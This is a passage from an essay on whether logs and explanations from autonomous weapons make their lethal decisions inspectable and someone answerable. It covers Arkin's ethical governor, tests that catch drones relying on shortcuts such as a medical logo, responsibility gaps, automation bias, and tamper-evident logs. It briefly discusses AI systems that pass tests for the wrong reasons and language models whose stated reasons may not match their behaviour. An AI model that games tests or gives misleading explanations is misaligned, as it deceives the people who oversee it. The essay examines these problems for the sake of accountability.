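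A grade of A for double intention would be hard to interpret without the weapon's reasoning. In the convoy simulation, Arkin's ethical governor searched for the least harmful position for the bomb but never tried the missile. A tester might reasonably give it an A for the search, or refuse one because it never tried the missile. A commander could not tell from the grade alone what kind of effort the weapon makes to spare civilians.

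The graph is more useful than the score because an auditor can challenge each claim separately. However, the smaller claims may not be enough to establish the larger one. For example, simulations could fully support the claim "the drone never damaged a hospital on its map", but "the weapon avoids harming hospitals" could still be false because the drone might hit a field hospital that opened yesterday and isn't on the map.

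### Can testing behaviour replace inspecting reasoning?

Under its newest buying plans, the US military will use performance in competitions, exercises and combat to decide which autonomous systems to buy in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. A letter of 19 October about Project Agincourt, which aims to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, says that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper".

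There is a good case for testing autonomous weapons in realistic exercises. Someone who reads a drone's rules cannot tell whether its camera works in smoke, but an exercise with real smoke would quickly show it. Combat is a poor place to discover ethical faults, because civilians may die before anyone notices them. Winning is not evidence of lawful conduct either, since an unlawful attack can succeed.

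Behaviour can also be right for a bad reason. In one of Devitt's examples, a combatant sees Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, helping a person and concludes that the person is a civilian. The conclusion happens to be true, but the reasoning is unreliable because the charity also treats fighters.

Suppose two drones hold fire in this situation. One has checked that the person is unarmed and has taken no part in the fighting, while the other holds fire whenever it detects the charity's logo. If every civilian in the tests stands near a logo and no fighter does, both drones get perfect results. But only the second drone attacks a civilian who is walking home from the clinic, with no logo nearby.

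Better tests could separate them. Devitt discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that knowledge has to *track* the facts, so a person who knows something would not still believe it if it were false. Testers can apply this by removing the logo while keeping the civilian, then pairing the logo with a fighter. The second drone fails both tests. By running many such variants in simulation, testers can learn something about a weapon's reasoning without reading it.

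The testers still have to think of removing the logo. A drone could rely on a vehicle's colour, the time of day or other details, and the testers cannot try every combination. If the drone's record contains the line "medical logo present, therefore civilian", a reviewer can spot the mistake in a single case and knows which variant to run next.

In another of Devitt's examples, the problem would be very hard to detect from behaviour alone. An enemy hacks a tank's normally reliable data feed and inserts a false report of civilians in front of a military building, hoping to prevent an attack. By coincidence, civilians really are walking past. If the tank's crew hold fire, they have done the right thing, and they would get full marks on a test that scored only the decision. An autonomous weapon with the same feed could too. An investigator would have to trace the report to its source to discover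 that the enemy controlled the information the weapon relied on.

Test ports could let reviewers check behaviour and reasoning together, by changing a scenario and seeing which internal step changes with it. The port could show which fact triggered a rule in a rule-based program, but it might show only the stated reason of a language model, and reviewers would still have to test whether that reason actually led to the behaviour.

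DARPA's invitation asks teams to plan what they will observe over a system's whole life, including its deployment and use. A port that works only in the laboratory cannot help anyone investigate a real attack, so a weapon in service would have to record the same information.

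## Does a readable record make anyone answerable?

Even if a weapon records everything an investigator might want, nobody may be held responsible for the people it kills. Inspecting a decision means finding out how the weapon reached it, while holding someone responsible means deciding that a particular person must account for the deaths and may deserve punishment. Either can happen without the other. If a commander releases an attack drone over a crowded market and its log burns up in the explosion, a court can still convict the commander. The drone that destroyed the city bus left a clear record, but that record led only to a database entry with no author.

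### The responsibility gap

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for deaths caused by autonomous weapons that learn from experience and pick their own targets. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, and they could not foresee what it would learn. The commander sent it out but did not control its choice of target. The weapon made the choice, but nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow held that soldiers can fight a war justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths they cause, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

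A log would not fill this *responsibility gap*. It might show that a drone attacked a school bus because the drone had learned during the mission to associate yellow vehicles with ammunition deliveries. Investigators would then know the cause, but Sparrow could still ask whom to blame.

Miller (2025), a philosopher, replies in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* that unpredictability does not remove responsibility. If politicians or commanders used a weapon that they knew or should have known might behave unpredictably, they are responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. In the school bus example, whoever let the drone keep learning during a mission would have to explain why. Miller thinks a weapon that cannot learn during a mission might be predictable enough for some uses, such as trench warfare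 in an area that civilians left long ago. He would still prohibit weapons that nobody can override.

When many people share responsibility, each may claim to have very little of it. In Miller's example, a soldier reports a man who appears to be burying a bomb, analysts confirm the report from drone video, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Miller holds each of them individually responsible for their own part and jointly responsible for the man's death. Armed forces can create further responsibilities by writing them into people's jobs. If an officer had been assigned to remove old entries from the target database, investigators of the bus attack would have known whom to question.

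A record of the weapon's reasoning cannot establish whether a person "knew or should have known." Investigators would need the test reports the commander received, any complaints from earlier missions, and the name of whoever accepted the risk. Arkin's responsibility advisor, which requires a named operator to accept each order before a mission, would record only part of this.

Even so, a carefully tested weapon might fail in a way nobody could have foreseen, as the philosopher Eric Riesen accepts. He borrows the engineering idea of a tolerance level, the limits within which a system should work as intended. In his view, the regulator or engineer answers for what happens within those limits, and the user answers for using the weapon outside them. Nobody would be to blame for some unforeseen deaths, but Riesen considers that acceptable in exchange for protecting soldiers.

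### Responsibility as an engineering problem

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, objects to this whole way of thinking. She discusses Riesen's argument in *Engineering Moral Failure?*, a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025). In her view, such proposals turn moral responsibility into "a functional category", something engineers can assign to whichever part of a system handles it best.

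One of Schwarz's examples is an argument that armies ought to replace soldiers with autonomous weapons, because armies have a duty to minimise trauma and only beings with a conscience can suffer trauma from an order to kill. She points out that this argument is about what killing does to the killer and leaves out the person who dies. Another philosopher, Duncan MacIntosh, would sometimes hand the decision to kill to a machine because it has no conscience to injure.

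Schwarz argues that moral responsibility exists only between people, who can hurt one another and expect others to judge what they do. A program can calculate an answer, but it has no such relationship with anyone. She fears that people who work within these systems will come to see their own judgment as a weak component that needs replacing.

A civilian accident shows how responsibility can disappear even when the causes are clear. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Schwarz lists several causes: engineers had built in a braking delay for comfort, the software did not allow for people crossing outside a marked crossing, and the safety driver was not watching the road. Only the driver faced criminal charges, although research suggests that people find it almost impossible to keep watching a self-driving car. In *Human-AI Interaction in the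 Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark warned a UK parliamentary committee about a more extreme case, in which an armed force blames "a predesignated scapegoat", someone who clearly could not have understood or stopped the machine.

Schwarz's criticism is strongest against proposals that aim to spare people's consciences. It is weaker against rules written down so that others can challenge them, such as Arkin's table of acceptable civilian harm. Schwarz also gives no data showing that people who write such rules judge worse than others. Her criticism applies better to the operator, who may never learn that there was a moral question if they see only "permission to fire".

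### Leaders who feel cleared

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, worries most about commanders and other leaders. He warns that they may treat machine outputs as "moral insulation", which he also calls a "moral car wash". Calculations, confidence scores and approval steps come between the leader and the killing, until the leader feels that the system authorised it.

A readable record could make the problem worse. Suppose a commander reads: "Target identified, 97 percent. No prohibition applies. Expected civilian deaths: two. Limit: three." Each line may correctly describe what the program did, but together they make it look as if nothing is left to decide. A cautious commander might be more uneasy with a program that displayed only the word "attack".

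Filler wants to keep records, but he distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. An audit trail provides evidence against a commander but does not excuse one. He compares the commander's responsibility to that of a US Navy captain, who under Navy rules is responsible for the ship even while asleep. He also thinks a commander who refuses to use AI may share the blame for civilian deaths that the AI could reasonably have prevented.

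In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, expects some operators to feel more responsible. Alexander points out that the commander of a Marine company cannot control each Marine's actions but still feels morally responsible for them. Someone who sends out an autonomous weapon might feel the same if it killed civilians, and might suffer lasting guilt. Alexander argues from philosophy and from research on soldiers who became attached to robots, so the prediction still needs testing on people who operate autonomous weapons.

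Filler and Alexander may both be right, but about different people. An operator who watches a family die on a screen may feel guilty about a choice she did not make, while the general who approved the weapon reads a weekly total. Filler himself describes how accountability can fall more heavily on people at the bottom of an organisation than on those at the top.

### What soldiers leave out of their reports

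Defenders of ethical autonomous weapons answer that investigators already depend on poor witnesses. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* cites a US Army medical study from the Iraq War that it says found a staggering number of war crimes that troops had seen but not reported. A soldier who saw a friend shoot a prisoner has strong reasons to keep quiet. Honest witnesses can also misremember, as the students in the libel experiment did with their own earlier ratings. Software lacks the soldier's motive to protect a friend, and a log made at the time does not depend on memory. Arkin hoped that robots working alongside soldiers would report violations by anyone they observed.

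Explicit constraints could add a record of what the operator was warned about, which a video recording lacks. An operator who overrode the ethical governor to attack a hospital could not later claim to have been unaware of the hospital, because the log would contain the warning.

*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* applies this to the 2015 US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. It argues that a drone of Arkin's design would not have fired at the hospital by itself, though a human might have overridden it. Holding fire would have depended on somebody entering the hospital's coordinates beforehand, or on the drone recognising a protective emblem.

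Logs would be most useful against someone who openly forced an attack, and less useful against an officer who raised the convoy's military necessity score from 2 to 5 to allow more civilian deaths. The log would contain the 5, but the officer could claim to have believed it was the right score.

The argument also supports only weapons whose reasoning people can inspect. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* proposes supplementing Arkin's rules with neural networks that learn moral habits. Arkin objects that such a weapon could not justify its choices. The article replies that people also produce "after-the-fact rationalizations" when asked for reasons, so nobody should demand more of a robot. But then investigators would get the same unreliable kind of explanation from the weapon as from a soldier, and the log would lose much of its advantage.

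### Can a commander's judgment replace an explanation?

Some armed forces will probably use weapons whose decisions cannot be explained well. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that trained human judgment can partly make up for this. They use the example of a skilled animal handler, who cannot read a dog's mind but learns from small cues what it is about to do. Similarly, a commander with long experience of an opaque system may learn when to rely on it and when it is close to its limits.

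Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a resource that runs down with tiredness and stress. By default, a commander should not use an opaque system. The main exception is when she expects her judgment to run out before she has made all the decisions that need it, and no colleague or more predictable system can take over enough of the work. She might then let the opaque system shoot down incoming missiles while she decides about everything else. They imagine a meter that runs from 100 down to 0. If she delegated tasks and finished the day well above 0, she delegated too much. Planning to finish near 0 seems risky, because it would leave her little judgment to deal with a surprise.

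Wood and Rebera argue for the proposal but report no trial of it. They note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, which would make the system hard to get to know. A handler who received a new dog every month would not know any of them well. Tired people can also misjudge how tired they are. Wood and Rebera partly address this by expecting superiors to take such decisions away from anyone unfit to make them.

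Trained judgment might therefore prevent some wrongful attacks, but it cannot give an investigator the reason for the software's error. "The system seemed unsure" could explain why a commander held back, but not why the software mistook an ambulance for a missile launcher. Wood and Rebera themselves offer judgment as an addition to technical explanations and institutional rules.

Their view does make it harder to use ignorance as an excuse, because they hold that a commander who lacks a minimal understanding of a system ought not to use it. Filler similarly argues that commanders who cannot say when a system is reliable have not earned the authority to delegate killing to it. If such a commander used the weapon that destroyed the ambulance, an investigator could fault the decision to use it without knowing why the software failed.

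### Three minutes to read a graph

Thagard's graph of the Vincennes decision has 36 links. At five seconds a link, an officer would need three minutes to read it, and the ship's captain had less than five. A formal proof would take even longer to follow, so people have to study it before the mission.

Miller describes a case in which an operator can physically press the override button but has no time to make an informed decision. Responsibility then lies mainly with the commanders who chose to deploy the weapon in those conditions. Filler also places most of the control earlier, in testing, legal limits and mission orders. Enemark suggests slowing the software so that people can keep up, though the delay would probably make a gun too slow to stop a missile.

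People are under pressure to spend less time reading the record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, US software that helps identify targets. Using it, 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the recent war against Iran, it reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

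### Deferring to the machine

Even with enough time, people may accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Psychologists call relying too much on a machine *automation bias*. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is *algorithm aversion*.

Kahn and colleagues tested both in a survey experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey. Each cadet first tried to identify a target, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets' results with those of 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education.

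The cadets were less prone to these distortions than the public and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove military training made the difference. West Point may attract or select people who are good at this kind of task. The cadets were also volunteers taking a survey with no lives at stake, and they took a median of 12 minutes to complete it. A lieutenant who has approved 40 correct recommendations since midnight might treat the next one very differently.

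Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made significantly more errors from automation bias with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. A very reliable weapon could therefore make its supervisors, including that lieutenant, less likely to notice its rare mistakes.

The experiment tested reactions to advice about a target, not to a moral explanation. A clear list of reasons might help an officer find a weak one, but it might also make the recommendation more persuasive, even when it is wrong.

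### Who holds the log?

Armed forces have understandable reasons for secrecy. If enemy fighters learn that a weapon never attacks near landmarks, they can gather there. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* considers it highly unlikely that states and manufacturers will let the rest of the world "look under the hood". It proposes realistic demonstrations instead, with each state certifying its own weapons and perhaps filing a declaration with the United Nations or the Red Cross. Outsiders would learn that a review had taken place, but they would have to trust the state's account of what it found.

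After an unlawful attack, the armed force under suspicion would usually hold the log. It might delete an entry, delay the log's release or classify the whole file. Filler recommends tamper-resistant logs but adds that they cannot replace accountability.

One common technique gives each log entry a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. An army with the only copy of the log could recalculate them all, so it would need to send the latest fingerprint regularly to an outside body, such as a court. The fingerprint would not reveal the log's contents, but the court could later use it to check whether the army had altered the log.

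This method cannot force an army to hand over the log, nor can it show that the entries were true when written. A false report that a building was empty would still have a valid fingerprint. Courts could deal with some refusals if the law let them hold a missing log against the armed force that should have kept it.

### Being killed by a machine

Suppose a drone finds an enemy soldier bathing alone in a river. He is a lawful target, no civilians are nearby, and the drone kills him. Its log passes all five audit tests, an independent court receives a complete copy, and a named commander accepts responsibility for the attack.

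Some people would still object that killing in war, however terrible, should remain something one human being does to another. As Filler presents the objection, an algorithm reduces the enemy to a data point, and being "processed and terminated" this way is an indignity. A human soldier might have seen the man bathing and let him live. Enemark points out that soldiers have sometimes shown this kind of mercy when the rules allowed them to kill. A better log would only describe more exactly how the program had processed the man.

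The main reply is that if autonomous weapons were less cruel than soldiers and better at sparing civilians, the lives they saved might outweigh the indignity. A critic could also point out that a gunner who shells the riverbank from ten miles away knows nothing about the bather either, so the objection seems to apply to much of ordinary warfare too. Supporters of the objection can answer that the gunner at least chose to fire at that place at that moment, while the drone's commander may have approved only a category, "enemy soldiers".

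That difference matters, but it is hard to see why it should matter more than the lives of a village of civilians who would survive only if the machine did the fighting. This reply holds only if the weapon would spare them, and Arkin's simulations did not test whether his could.
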